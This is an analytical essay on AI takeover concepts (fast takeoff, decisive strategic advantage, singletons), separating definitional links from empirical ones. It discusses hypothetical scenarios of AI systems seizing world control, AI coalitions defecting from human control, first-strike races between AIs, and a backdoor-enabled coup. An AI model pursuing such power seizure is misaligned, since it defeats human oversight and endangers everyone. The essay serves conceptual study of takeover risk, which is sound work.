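# Decisive strategic advantage, unipolarity and fast takeoff: which links hold by definition and which are empirical claims

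## The three ideas and the scenario that joined them

In the best-known story of AI takeover, one research project builds an AI that can improve its own design. Each improvement makes the AI better at finding the next, and within days it goes from below human ability to far above it. Rival projects have no time to catch up, so the AI (or, in some tellings, the people who control it) overpowers everyone else and rules from then on.

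In *AI Go Foom* (2008), the economist Robin Hanson summarized what he took to be the reasoning of the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. In this argument, a machine has an edge in improving itself because it can rewrite all of its source code, while people mostly change themselves only by thinking new thoughts. The machine's growth may be slow at first, but it speeds up as the machine gets smarter, and a system that grows faster eventually wins however far behind it starts. With a large enough edge, one computer could go in a few days from less than human intelligence to being smart enough to take over the world. Hanson doubted all this and restated it in order to answer it. Yudkowsky replied that his actual thesis was that once a system uses its ideas to improve its own efficiency, its growth curve is either flat or, above some threshold, explosive.

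The story contains three ideas: progress is very fast, one actor gains enough power to take over the world, and one actor ends up in charge. They are easy to treat as one idea because the classic version combines them, and writers still join them. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a first actor that uses its advantage to stop all other AI programs by force, which would make its dominance permanent. The opposite ideas are also combined. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a retelling of the 2008 argument, the gradual scenario also has many actors, with various people improving various technologies over decades or centuries.

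### Bostrom's terms

Most of the vocabulary for taking the story apart comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom uses "takeoff" for the passage from roughly human-level machine intelligence to a level far beyond the combined abilities of humanity, and sorts takeoffs by how long that passage lasts. *Superintelligence 6*, a chapter summary that Katja Grace wrote for an online reading group, gives the bands: minutes to days for a fast takeoff, months or years for a moderate one, decades or centuries for a slow one. These durations are examples more than borders, and a takeoff of three weeks has no obvious label. They also leave the starting date open. A fast takeoff could begin next year or in two hundred years. (Other writers use "fast takeoff" in other senses.)

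*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) points out that fast-takeoff scenarios rest on two assumptions, that added intelligence produces a large speed-up (the "multiplier") and that the absolute timescale is short. The first can hold without the second, since a tenfold speed-up of a century's work still leaves a decade of work. The paper also expresses doubt that discoveries which depend on physical experiments could come quickly enough.

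Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage, or DSA, as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient to enable an actor to achieve complete world domination. The other advantages could include money, allies or surprise. The word "enable" means that the definition describes what the holder is in a position to do, but it leaves some room for interpretation about how strictly to read this and whether two actors could be in such a position at once. Whether an actor has a DSA also depends on what others have. The EA Forum's online reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage* gives the example of a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 but might not be enough today. By the same reasoning, an AI system that gives its owner a DSA on the day it is finished may no longer do so once others have something similar.

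"Singleton" is the oldest of the terms. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005), a write-up of informal remarks from 2002, defines it as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". This agency could prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and exert effective control over major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A world dictatorship could qualify, as could a democratic world republic or a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart. Bostrom also counts a moral code, provided that it enforces itself and coordinates behaviour across the whole world. A government of the entire Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies lay within reach.

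A singleton could contain a wide variety of agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does. This makes the terms "unipolar" and "multipolar" ambiguous, because they can refer to the number of actors with dominant capability, the number with supreme authority, or the number of advanced AI systems. A world republic with ten thousand superintelligent machines living under its laws would be unipolar by the second measure and multipolar by the third. The ambiguity is easy to miss in the classic scenario, where all three numbers are one.

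### The debate before the definitions

The 2014 book named parts of an existing argument. Hanson and Yudkowsky had debated the scenario on a shared blog in late 2008, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate eBook* collects their posts with a transcript of a live rematch in 2011. Yudkowsky used "FOOM" to mean a fast, local increase in capability, where "fast" meant weeks or hours rather than years or decades. The AI would end up far smarter than anything else around and could quickly make advances that would take humans decades. Yudkowsky observes in his post *Recursive Self-Improvement* that most critics object to "fast", whereas Hanson objected to "local".

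Hanson could accept that machines might greatly change the economy's growth and still doubt that a single machine would far outpace the rest of the world. On this view, minds are like cities. Cities work well because of countless details, and nobody has a theory that would improve them all at once, so no one city suddenly becomes vastly better than the rest.

Yudkowsky cared less about the exact speed of takeoff than the word "FOOM" suggests. His argument for speed starts by comparing two bond owners. One spends the interest, so wealth grows in a straight line, y = mt. The other reinvests it, so growth is proportional to what has already accumulated, dy/dt = my, and wealth grows exponentially. *Hard Takeoff*, a post in the same series, argues that when an AI's output feeds back into its own design, progress should either peter out or explode, and is unlikely to land in the narrow range between,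 which people would experience as gradual. One commenter objected that m can take any value, so the equation doesn't set a boundary between slow and fast. This seems right about the equation, although Yudkowsky had said that such equations could not really describe a self-improving AI.

In *What I Think, If Not Why*, a list of positions from the same debate, Yudkowsky wrote that the core argument did not require a FOOM to happen within a week and would still hold if it took two years. Hanson answered that if the AI became visible after one year, the world might have a year in which to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that keeping a secret for two years is difficult but hardly unheard of. Rivals would have no time to respond to a FOOM lasting days, but the two-year version assumes that they fail to respond because they don't know about it, and that claim about secrecy needs its own support.

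### When a link holds by definition

"A bachelor is unmarried" and "a bachelor is untidy" have the same grammatical form, but only the first is true by definition. The description "married bachelor" contradicts itself, so no census could find one. Tidy bachelors may be so rare that nobody has ever met one, but the description is still consistent, so untidiness is not part of what "bachelor" means.

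The same test works for any pair of ideas. A link from A to B holds by definition if A without B would be a contradiction. If even one far-fetched case of A without B is consistent, the link is empirical, and finding out how often it holds takes evidence.

An empirical link can still be very strong. A wine glass that falls onto a stone floor nearly always breaks, though nothing in the meaning of "fall" guarantees it. A far-fetched counterexample can therefore show that a link doesn't hold by definition without making it any less likely to hold in practice. A link can hold by definition in only one direction. Every bachelor is unmarried, but an unmarried person may be a widow. Whether a link holds by definition also depends on the definition used. If "bachelor" means someone with a Bachelor of Arts, a bachelor may be married. Similarly, if two writers mean different things by "fast takeoff"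 or read "decisive" more or less strictly, the same sentence may be true by definition for one and a bold prediction for the other.

### The chain from speed to a single ruler

The classic scenario runs through three links, and each has its own way of failing.

**From speed to lead.** A lead is how far the first actor is ahead in capability, and a lag is the time the second actor needs to reach the first one's present level. Bostrom connects speed with leads because, if rival projects are typically months apart, the first project will finish a takeoff lasting days before the second begins its own. Speed might also create a lead by abruptly changing which resources matter. In the comments on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), the reading-group post on Bostrom's next chapter, the AI researcher Paul Christiano imagined that capacity for AI research suddenly became most of what is valuable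 in the world. A company with 0.01% of the world's resources could then find itself with 90%. Christiano thought the same change would not matter much if it were slow. One could test the link between speed and leads by looking for a very fast takeoff in which nobody pulls far ahead.

**From lead to DSA.** An actor that is ahead of its rivals has a DSA only if its advantage is enough to dominate them. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that very advanced AI might give its owner a DSA over competitors who have only today's systems, but not over competitors whose AI is slightly behind. It therefore takes the central question to be whether any actor is likely to get a large enough lead. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) asks what superintelligence would have to do to confer a decisive military advantage, a narrower notion than a DSA. One condition is that the AI undermine a nuclear power's ability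 to threaten retaliation credibly. The paper adds that if AI spread gradually through economies, as the technologies of the Industrial Revolution did, the leading state would not necessarily gain such an advantage.

**From DSA to singleton.** This step goes from being able to dominate the world to a world with one decision-maker at the top. Bostrom asked separately whether a project with a DSA would choose to use it to form a singleton, given the costs, the risks and the chance that the conspirators would fall out among themselves. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* also warns that a state which wins an AI race may fail to keep its own internal stability. This matters because a singleton, by definition, must be able to fend off threats from within.

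The arrows run from left to right, and reversing one produces a new claim. Bostrom's 2005 note describes a decisive technological lead as one of several routes to a singleton. Others include worldwide convergence on the same values and growing support for global institutions after a catastrophe.

### Why the kind of link matters

Suppose a landlord thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the next tenant will be a bachelor. The chance of an unmarried bachelor is also 30 percent, because the extra word adds nothing. If half of all bachelors are untidy, the chance of an untidy bachelor is 15 percent. In general

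P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A),

and a definitional link from A to B fixes the last factor at 1. An empirical link leaves it to be estimated, and anything below 1 lowers the probability of the combined story.

The same goes for forecasts of takeover. If one part of the scenario implies another by definition, listing both as dangers counts one danger twice, and accepting the first while doubting the second is incoherent. If the link is empirical, someone can accept the first and doubt the second, and governments can try to break the link, for example by narrowing a lead or protecting a nuclear deterrent. Mistaking an empirical link for a definitional one can also lead people to overlook a danger. If they believe that only a fast takeoff could produce a DSA, they will stop watching for a DSA when progress turns out to be slow.

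Grace's summary of the takeoff chapter illustrates the difference. It lays out the case for a fairly rapid takeoff in ten numbered steps. The first equates growth in intelligence with optimization power (the effort going into improving a system) divided by recalcitrance (how hard the system is to improve), and it is the only step labeled "true by definition". Three of the others are conclusions from earlier steps. The remaining six are premises about the world, such as that recalcitrance will not grow much between the point where the AI does most of its own improving and superintelligence. The equation would be true even if AI stagnated for a century, so all the forecasting is in the six premises. Grace, who did not find the argument convincing, thought the most controversial premise was that a high ratio of optimization power to recalcitrance either produces explosive growth or makes it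 easy to reach the point where the AI does most of its own improving.

A definitional link is tested against the wording of the definitions and the cases that people can construct under them. These cases can be fictional, as long as they are consistent. Historical cases can count against a claimed definitional link, because anything that has happened must be possible, but no number of favourable cases can prove one.

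Empirical links need other kinds of support. Growth models help with the step from speed to lead, but their results depend on assumptions that must be checked against measured gaps between AI developers and the rate at which ideas spread. The step from lead to decisive strategic advantage (DSA) needs military analysis and past cases in which one side was far ahead. The step from DSA to singleton needs evidence about how holders of great advantages used them and what they lost by doing so. Expert estimates can fill gaps at any of these steps, with the usual reservations about forecasts of events that have no close precedent.

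Whether a country had a DSA may be unclear even in a well-documented case. The readers of *Superintelligence 7* disagreed over whether the United States had one when it alone possessed atomic bombs. One thought it could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities while quickly building more weapons. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing most of its manufacturing capacity to the Germans in 1941 and 1942, and that losing a few more cities might only have prompted it to overrun the rest of Europe. They disagreed about bombers, air defences and how much loss Stalin would have accepted, although they agreed on what the term meant.

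## Does decisive strategic advantage imply a single dominant actor?

Bostrom defines a DSA by what it would enable, so an actor could have one and never dominate anyone. The definition therefore doesn't imply a single ruler. Whether two actors could have a DSA at the same time depends on how strictly one reads "enable".

### Having the ability and using it

A decisive strategic advantage (DSA) does not by definition make its holder dominant, because the holder may never use it. A state could, without contradiction, be able to disarm every other state and spend the next fifty years not doing so. Daniel Kokotajlo's *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021) mentions several ways in which the holder of a DSA might not end up in charge. The holder might be too cautious or too ethical to try, or might try and fail through bad luck.

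Bostrom also defines a singleton partly by its ability to fend off threats and exert control over its domain. Even if abilities are enough to make an actor a singleton, an actor with an unused DSA seems not to qualify in most cases, because being able to gain control is different from being able to exert it. For example, a state that would need a six-month campaign to subdue the others cannot yet set their taxes.

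The difference between having a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) and being a singleton shrinks as takeover gets easier. Bostrom imagines a nation that could disarm all the others at the press of a button, without hurting anyone. He also allows for a machine singleton that only enforces a few background conditions, such as basic security, and that people would hardly notice in daily life. A nation that never presses its button is hard to distinguish from a singleton that almost never intervenes. The distinction is clear enough when a DSA takes effort, time or risk to use.

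So the link from DSA to singleton is empirical, and it depends on what actors with a DSA tend to do. Bostrom thinks an AI would be more likely than a state to use one. *Superintelligent takeover*, a Dialogue Review magazine article based on the relevant chapter of *Superintelligence*, gives three reasons: attitudes to risk, internal coordination and cost.

People rarely stake everything they own on an even chance of doubling it, and states rarely gamble all their territory to gain more. An AI might not be this cautious. Suppose an AI controls 1 percent of the world's resources and can try to take all of them, but loses everything if it fails. If it values resources in proportion to their quantity, the attempt is worth making at any chance of success above 1 percent. If it values them by their square root, so that each extra unit matters less than the one before, the chance has to be above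 10 percent. A commenter in Katja Grace's reading group argued that the United States, during its nuclear monopoly, would probably have refused a gamble with even odds of hegemony and destruction, but that an AI without risk aversion or moral constraints might have accepted it.

However, this reason becomes weaker as the DSA becomes stronger, because an actor that is almost certain to succeed takes little risk by trying. Fear of failure would then do little to hold back even a timid state. The argument about risk mostly applies to doubtful advantages, which some people would not call decisive.

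The coordination problem is that conspirators have to worry about each other. In Bostrom's example, sixty people in a group of a hundred can seize power and disenfranchise the other forty. But thirty-five of the sixty could then do the same to the remaining twenty-five, and twenty of those thirty-five to the remaining fifteen. Each of the sixty therefore has a reason to leave the old rules alone. An AI that is a single agent with one set of goals doesn't have this problem, although Bostrom accepts that a group of people controlling an AI might.

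*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* describes how the same worry could arise inside a state. Whoever controls a superintelligent system could use it to subvert the existing political and military authorities in a "snap coup", for instance through a backdoor an engineer had put into the system. Fear of such a coup might make a government reluctant to use its DSA. If the coup did happen, the DSA would pass from a government with many internal checks to a few people with none.

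It seems right that even a successful nuclear conquest in the 1940s would have been horrifying, and that a bloodless victory would tempt many more governments. But better technology is what would make the victory bloodless, and that applies to a state with superintelligent AI as much as to the AI itself, so it gives no reason to expect the AI to be less restrained than its owner.

One member of the reading group objected that the whole argument assumes selfish AIs. Another replied that an AI with unselfish aims, such as preventing murder and torture, might also want lasting control, because control would help it achieve them. The reply is convincing on that point, but the argument still seems to lack a reason to expect that the AI will want control. Bostrom's considerations mostly make it plausible that obstacles such as fear and infighting wouldn't stop an AI that wanted to rule. Whether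 it wants to depends on the goals and constraints that its developers manage to give it, and an AI that refused on principle to seize power might leave a DSA unused for longer than any government would.

States may also try to show in advance that they would hold back from using a DSA. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) discusses how a state with powerful AI could reassure worried foreign governments, for example by writing respect for sovereignty into the specifications of its AI models. Such measures could work only if a state can have a DSA without using it.

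### Can two actors hold a DSA at once?

On the stricter reading of "enable", an actor has a DSA only if it can secure world domination whatever its rivals do. This is a *DSA against any response*, and two rivals cannot both have one. If North and South, two rival states, both had one, each would have a plan that ends in its complete domination of the world whatever the other does. If both carried out their plans, each would completely dominate the other, which is impossible.

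Both states may well lack a decisive strategic advantage, as they would if each could always deny victory to the other. The argument limits how many actors can hold one but doesn't show that any actor does.

Certainty is a lot to ask, since even an overwhelming attack can go wrong. The argument survives if one relaxes this. Let *p* be the chance of success that an actor can guarantee for itself against any response. If North and South can both guarantee *p*, and both carry out their plans, then North ends up dominant with a probability of at least *p* and so does South. These outcomes exclude each other, so their probabilities cannot add up to more than 1:

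*p* + *p* ≤ 1, and therefore *p* ≤ 1/2.

Therefore, if "decisive" means a guaranteed chance above one half, at most one actor can have a decisive advantage. If a guaranteed chance of 30 percent is enough, three actors could have one, but not four. The chances can also be unequal. For example, if North can guarantee 90 percent, nobody else can guarantee more than 10.

Because *p* is a guaranteed minimum, it can be well below a side's current chance of winning. North might have a 95 percent chance of winning tomorrow because South suspects nothing, yet be unable to guarantee even half of that against a South on full alert. The limit also does not apply to beliefs. North's and South's generals may each put their own side's guaranteed chance at 80 percent. At least one side must be mistaken, but both might act on what they believe.

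On the looser reading, an actor has a DSA if it can secure domination provided that it acts before its rivals do. Two actors can hold this *DSA by moving first* at the same time. Suppose North and South could each completely disarm the other by striking first, leaving the loser unable to respond. Whichever struck while the other waited would rule the world. Before either strikes, both are in a position to take over, because each one's ability to do so depends on the other waiting. Neither has a *DSA against any response*, since its rival could respond to a planned attack by attacking sooner.

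Two rival states can hold the two kinds of DSA at the same time. Suppose that North's attack always lands first when both states attack, but South would win if it attacked and North did not. North then has a DSA against any response, and South has one that depends on moving first. North can guarantee victory only by attacking, so it could still lose to a weaker rival if it held back.

Some writers use the looser sense for advantages that are decisive only if the holder acts quickly enough. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) describes military technologies that could set off arms races in which "whoever strikes first has a decisive advantage". Scott Alexander's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* (2025), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares superintelligence to a nuclear monopoly that a rival is about to break. The owner has a strong incentive to act because it will lose the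 advantage if it waits.

How long two such states could coexist depends on what they want and what they expect each other to do. In a simple model, world domination is worth 1, defeat is worth 0, peace is worth *v*, and simultaneous attacks give each side an even chance of winning. If North thinks that South will attack with probability *q*, then attacking is worth 1 − *q*/2 to North, and waiting is worth (1 − *q*)*v*. When peace is worth no more than domination, any chance of an attack by South makes it better for North to attack. If the losses from conquest are large enough that *v* = 1.5, North does better to wait as long as it thinks *q* is below 1/2. It is therefore always possible for two states to hold a decisive strategic advantage at once, but their coexistence may be very unstable.

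Kaj Sotala's *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (2018) describes a similar pressure at an earlier stage. Two AIs could each reach a DSA if they prepared for long enough, but the longer one prepares, the more likely the other is to move first. Suppose an AI has a 40 percent chance of succeeding today and would have a 60 percent chance next month, but there is an even chance that the other AI wins in the meantime. Waiting lowers its overall chance to 30 percent, so it should act today, although it will probably fail. Neither AI has a DSA yet on either reading, but the prospect of one is enough to make them dangerous.

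Bostrom's wording doesn't settle which reading is correct, but he writes about projects so close in capability that none of them has a DSA, which fits the strict reading better. The EA Forum entry also favors the strict reading. It suggests that domination may require being unassailable by existing or future attacks, and that this may be a much higher bar than the threat of destruction. So if two states can each destroy the other even after absorbing an attack, as in nuclear deterrence, neither has a DSA on either reading, because moving first would not leave either of them in charge.

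### Singletons that nobody had the power to impose

The existence of a singleton also does not imply that any actor had a DSA. Bostrom describes singletons that could form without anyone having been able to take over the world, including a self-enforcing moral code that requires its followers to treat each other better than they treat outsiders. Once enough people follow the code and can check on one another, outsiders do better by joining, and eventually everyone adopts it.

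Bostrom uses "decision-making agency" broadly enough to include a code and its followers, and also all the cultures of a world that has converged on the same values. The link fails even if the term is limited to agencies in the normal sense, such as a government with officials and a capital city. Suppose that two hundred states of similar strength vote to merge into a federal republic and hand over their armies to it. After the vote there is a single agency at the highest level, although no state had a DSA beforehand.

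Once the republic exists, it does have something close to a DSA. A singleton must be able to fend off internal threats, so the republic needs enough power to defeat a rebellious member. This requirement follows from the definition of "singleton", but the definition doesn't specify how the republic got that power, which could have been through a vote, a slow change of values or a war.

A member of Grace's reading group suggested that a singleton could do nothing except restrain evolutionary competition, for which it would need far less power than a conqueror. Paul Christiano doubted that such a limited power would be very important and wasn't sure what it would mean. Under Bostrom's 2005 definition, it would be a singleton only if it could also control such things as taxation and territory.

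### Coalitions and groups of AIs

North and South were separate actors, and the argument that only one can hold a DSA against any response relies on this. Consider three equally strong powers, any two of which could dominate the third whatever it did. There are three possible pairs, and each could guarantee its own domination if it formed. It may look as though there are three holders at once. But any two of these pairs have a member in common, who cannot carry out both plans. Two coalitions can therefore each have the power to guarantee domination so long as they overlap, and the argument only rules this out for coalitions with no member in common. (Majorities in a parliament work in the same way. Many different majorities are possible, but no two can outvote each other on the same bill.)

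None of the three powers has a DSA on its own. If two of them form an alliance, the alliance has one, and whether there is a single dominant actor depends on whether one counts the alliance or its members. Govind Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* counts an alliance as a single actor. In Pimpale's example, an enforceable treaty with strong punishments for countries that defect sets up a joint AI project modeled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. This would give the collective leadership of the countries in charge a DSA. They might then found a world government, or they might fall out over who should run it, in which case the DSA would not have led to a singleton.

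The largest possible human coalition, all of humanity, has no human opponents, so it trivially has a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) over the human world. Saying that "someone" has a DSA is therefore uninformative unless one specifies who.

The same holds for the parts of a country. Grace remarked in the reading group that even if the United States could have dominated the world with its first atomic bombs, any small group involved would have found it hard to do so. A president, an army and a laboratory may each be indispensable to a national DSA without having one of their own. Kokotajlo answers this sort of objection by arguing that small entities often gain control of large ones. A company might use advanced technology to take over the US government through lobbying and activism rather than war, and the company's own AIs might already have taken over the company. If the government had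 a DSA, whoever had taken it over would then have it too.

A group of AIs could take over even if no single AI were strong enough to do so alone. When a reader asked about AI systems turning on humanity together, in the comments on Kokotajlo's review, Kokotajlo described powerful AI systems that decide to defect and form a new coalition with AIs in charge, and compared this to a coup or revolution. Sotala's classification of scenarios also lists the AI's level of strategic advantage separately from the number of AIs, so one can combine a decisive advantage with either one AI or many.

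Whether to call such a group one actor depends on how it would behave after winning. A thousand copies of a system that reliably pursue the same goal are one actor for most purposes. A thousand systems with different goals that cooperate only to escape human control are more like wartime allies. Both groups might be able to take over the world, but it is much less clear that the second would then form a singleton.

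### Decisive advantages and unclosable leads

A lead is unclosable if no rival can ever eliminate it. A lead can be unclosable without being decisive, and vice versa.

*Against racing to AGI* numbers successive stages of AI progress as capability levels. It suggests that, to take over, an actor might need to be at level 30 while its competitors are at level 15. If a fifteen-level gap is required and the leader always stays exactly one level ahead (10 against 9, then 30 against 29), the leader can never take over, even though no competitor ever catches up.

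Kokotajlo uses a related analogy of two identical cars accelerating onto a highway. If one enters the ramp three seconds before the other, it stays three seconds ahead, but the distance between them grows. Even the size of the lead therefore depends on whether it is measured in time or distance, and whether the lead could ever become decisive is a separate empirical question.

A short monopoly is the opposite case. Suppose one actor will be ahead for only three months but could disarm everyone else within a week. It has a DSA for most of those three months, even though its rivals will catch up if it does nothing. *Against racing to AGI* points out that competitors with large resources might catch up by stealing an AI's weights, the numbers set by training that determine how it behaves. If nobody can prevent such theft, a very large and lasting lead is unlikely. But the leader could still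 have a DSA before the theft happens. Pimpale argues that an actor willing to use a DSA has a strong incentive to use the first one it gets, because competitors may catch up and it may not get another.

An actor with a DSA can also use it to make a temporary lead permanent. Bostrom's 2005 note describes an agency that uses its technological superiority to stop others from catching up, especially in areas that matter for its security. In that case, the lead becomes permanent because the agency already had the power to hold others back.

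*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* separates these stages when it describes the "dominance doctrine", the view that the first actor to create sufficiently advanced AI will be able to overpower everyone else. In this account, AI systems first take over most of AI research, which gives the leading actor an insurmountable lead in AI. The actor then uses this lead to develop new military technology that gives it a DSA. Finally, it can use the DSA to halt all other AI programs. The sequence could stop after the first stage, since an actor might stay ahead in AI research forever without finding anything that gets past its rivals' defences.

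### What later definitions add

Bostrom doesn't specify how long the domination has to last. *Demonstrating Restraint* does, defining a DSA as the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes "across all levers of power" and to sustain that position indefinitely. The three-month monopoly still qualifies under this definition if its holder could use it to secure lasting control. An actor that could conquer the world this year but would lose it again within a decade doesn't qualify, although it has a DSA on a literal reading of Bostrom.

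In the dominance doctrine, a DSA lets the leading power neutralize any adversary quickly, with little or no loss to itself, and then maintain a world order that nobody can challenge. A state that could win only by sacrificing half its population might meet Bostrom's definition, but not this one. The prospect of few losses removes one reason for restraint, which makes the holder more likely to act but doesn't guarantee it. Some proponents of the doctrine hope that a coalition of democracies would use its superiority to press other countries diplomatically into a non-proliferation agreement. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* also quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wrote that democracies might be able to "parlay their AI superiority into a durable advantage". Amodei evidently thinks democracies would still have to use their advantage to make it durable, whereas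 the dominance doctrine includes durability in what a DSA is.

Pimpale changes the definition more thoroughly. In this version, an actor has a DSA if it has the unilateral ability and the "plausible political will" to stop all others from developing technology stronger than its own while it continues its own development. Pimpale includes will on the grounds that an option an actor would never use, even in retaliation, can hardly count as a DSA. Whether an actor has a DSA therefore depends on its values as well as its means. A bioweapon that killed 99 percent of humanity and spared a chosen few might give a DSA to a terrorist group, but not to a democracy with the same weapon.

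If the definition of a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) also requires the will to use it, a DSA comes closer to implying a singleton but still doesn't guarantee one. A government may plausibly be willing to act and then decide against it, or it may act and fail. The requirement also makes a DSA harder to detect, because an observer has to judge intentions as well as capabilities. A change of government could create or end a DSA overnight without any change in technology.

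Defining DSA as the ability to halt rivals, rather than to dominate them, causes a different problem. Pimpale argues that an actor which could permanently stop its rivals' attacks and technological development, while still developing its own technology, would eventually dominate the world. This is a fairly plausible empirical claim. However, the final definition omits attacks and mentions only the development of stronger technology. A rival whose research has stopped may still have enough weapons to stay independent, so an actor could have a DSA in Pimpale's sense without being able to dominate everyone.

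The uniqueness argument also becomes less straightforward, because two actors can each be able to stop the other from overtaking them. If North and South could each sabotage any project that threatened to pull ahead, neither would ever face a stronger rival. The only obstacle to both being holders is the requirement that a holder continue its own development, and both states could meet it by advancing exactly in step.

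Sotala introduces a lower threshold, the *major strategic advantage*, because an AI that could never win might still kill a large part of humanity in a failed takeover. An actor has a major strategic advantage if its advantages are large enough to put society at risk of a catastrophe, meaning serious harm to people's well-being worldwide and at least ten million deaths. Any number of actors can have one, since one actor's ability to cause a catastrophe doesn't take away anyone else's. Sotala notes that a person with ordinary human intelligence and authority over a nuclear arsenal could already start a world war. We therefore can't infer from a major strategic advantage whether the world is unipolar, and having many holders may well be worse than having one.

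Kokotajlo eventually shifted from DSA to "points of no return" that AI could bring about. The phrase ordinarily refers to moments after which people can no longer avoid a bad outcome. One commenter suggested that an AI controlling more than half of the world's economic output could probably take over by brute force, and that the point of no return would come well before that.

A point of no return can occur without anyone holding a DSA. People might hand over so many tasks to competing AI systems that they could never take them back, even though no AI or company could dominate the rest. A DSA can also pass without a point of no return if its holder doesn't use it before others catch up. Points of no return seem more useful than DSAs for estimating how long there is left to act, but we can't infer from them how many actors are in charge before or after.

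With Bostrom's definition and its two readings, the answer to the question in the heading depends on what "unipolar" counts:

| What "unipolar" counts | Does a DSA against any response imply it? | Does a DSA by moving first imply it? | Does it imply that someone has a DSA? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability: one actor is dominant | Yes, in that nobody else can hold a DSA of this kind if the guaranteed chance must exceed one half. A rival may still have one by moving first. | No. Two states may each be able to disarm the other. | Only if "dominant" means able to take over the world. The strongest actor may be unable to. |
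| Rule: one decision-making agency is at the highest level | No. The holder may never act, or its members may fall out after winning. | No, for the same reasons, and a rival may also act first. | Not beforehand, since states can merge by agreement. Once the agency exists, it must be able to defend its supremacy. |
| AI systems: there is one advanced AI | No. The holder may be a coalition of AIs, or a state that runs thousands of them. | No. Two rival AIs may each be able to win by acting first. | No. The only advanced AI may be too weak to take over. |

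## What definitions of fast takeoff say about rivals

Suppose two AI labs, Alder and Birch, each build a system that takes three days to go from human level to superintelligence. Alder's takeoff starts on day 0 and Birch's on day 7. From day 3 until Birch finishes on day 10, Alder has the only superintelligence in the world, and for the first four of those days Birch's system is no better than human.

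Whether this is a fast takeoff, and whether the term implies that Alder has a lead, depends on the definition. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how advanced AI might arrive, notes that the criteria for a takeoff are generally ambiguous. Some definitions are based on time, others on the distance from a trend or the output of the whole economy. Some also include a comparison with rivals, so a fast takeoff implies a lead by definition. Under the other definitions, the link is empirical.

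### Takeoff by the clock

Bostrom defines takeoff speed by how long one system takes to get from human level to superintelligence. Alder's and Birch's systems each take three days, so both labs have a fast takeoff. Each takeoff would still be fast if the other lab didn't exist or had finished a year earlier.

Bostrom describes the end point, strong superintelligence, as vastly greater than the combined intellectual ability of contemporary humanity. "Contemporary" refers to people as they are now, so the description does not require a lead over everyone else at the time of the takeoff. The takeoff chart in *Superintelligence* has a "human baseline", the ability of a representative adult with the information and tools currently available in developed countries. Above it is a "civilization baseline", the combined ability of all humanity, which Bostrom also anchors to the present. Hanson took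 these flat lines to mean that the project would keep its innovations to itself and that everyone else's tools would hardly improve in the meantime. The definition requires neither, because a line that represents people's abilities today stays flat however quickly their tools improve.

Suppose present-day humanity has a combined score of 1 and superintelligence has a score of 100. If Alder stops improving when it reaches 100, both labs are at 100 on day 10 and neither has a lead. A lab could even complete a fast takeoff while far behind the rest of the world. If the rest of the world had already used its own AI to reach 5,000, a system that went from human level to 100 in three days would still meet the definition.

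With a moving baseline, however, completing a takeoff would imply a lead by definition. Suppose a system counted as superintelligent only once it surpassed everyone else combined, including their AI. At most one lab could meet this standard at a time, because if Alder's and Birch's systems both met it, each would have to be ahead of the other, which is impossible.

Other definitions based on clock time also don't involve a second project, and they mostly disagree about how short "fast" is. Sarma (2017), in *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, uses minutes, hours or days, and stresses that this is how fast the AI's intelligence changes, not how fast people see the world change. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law paper, allows a fast takeoff to last months, which Bostrom would call moderate. *Future progress in artificial intelligence*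 (2025), which reports on an expert survey from 2012 and 2013, calls two years a fast takeoff, although Bostrom co-wrote it. It also uses a lower end point, a machine that greatly surpasses every human in most professions but need not surpass humanity as a whole.

A more recent review, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), keeps Bostrom's durations and adds the question of whether people could observe the improvement in time to respond. On the "rapid" view it describes, AI that automates much of AI research could compress years of progress into months or weeks. This might be too fast for governance systems to track, even if the technology spread slowly through the economy. The review therefore compares the speed of AI progress with that of governments rather than rival labs, and a government could fall behind ten evenly matched labs as easily as behind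 one.

### Foom and the local explosion

Yudkowsky's definition of "FOOM" refers to rivals, because it requires the AI to end up far smarter than anything else around, including whatever other labs have at the time. Alder's takeoff is therefore a FOOM, but strictly speaking Birch's isn't, because by day 10 another system at least as smart already exists. The two labs did the same thing in the same length of time, and their takeoffs are classified differently only because Alder's came first.

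So a FOOM implies a lead. It doesn't quite imply a DSA, since an AI could be far smarter than everything else and still lack the means to defeat the world's armies, although Yudkowsky clearly expected it to find them. Speed seems less essential to the definition than the lead. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky says the same argument would apply to a two-year FOOM, which drops "weeks or hours" but keeps the lead.

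One commenter on Yudkowsky's *Hard Takeoff* used "hard" to mean a FOOM without warning, which makes a hard takeoff unexpected by definition. This commenter thought there might be years or decades of warning if the AI first had to become smart enough to rewrite an AI textbook. Another commenter made the empirical prediction that people would be unable to react even to a six-month takeoff, because the AI would probably stay hidden until it could create a singleton very suddenly.

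Yudkowsky's later paper, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, leaves rivals out of its definition. It starts from the mathematician I. J. Good's idea of an intelligence explosion, in which self-improvement continues until the result vastly exceeds human intelligence. It treats as a separate question whether such an explosion would be local or distributed. If Alder and Birch both reached superintelligence this way, both would have had an intelligence explosion.

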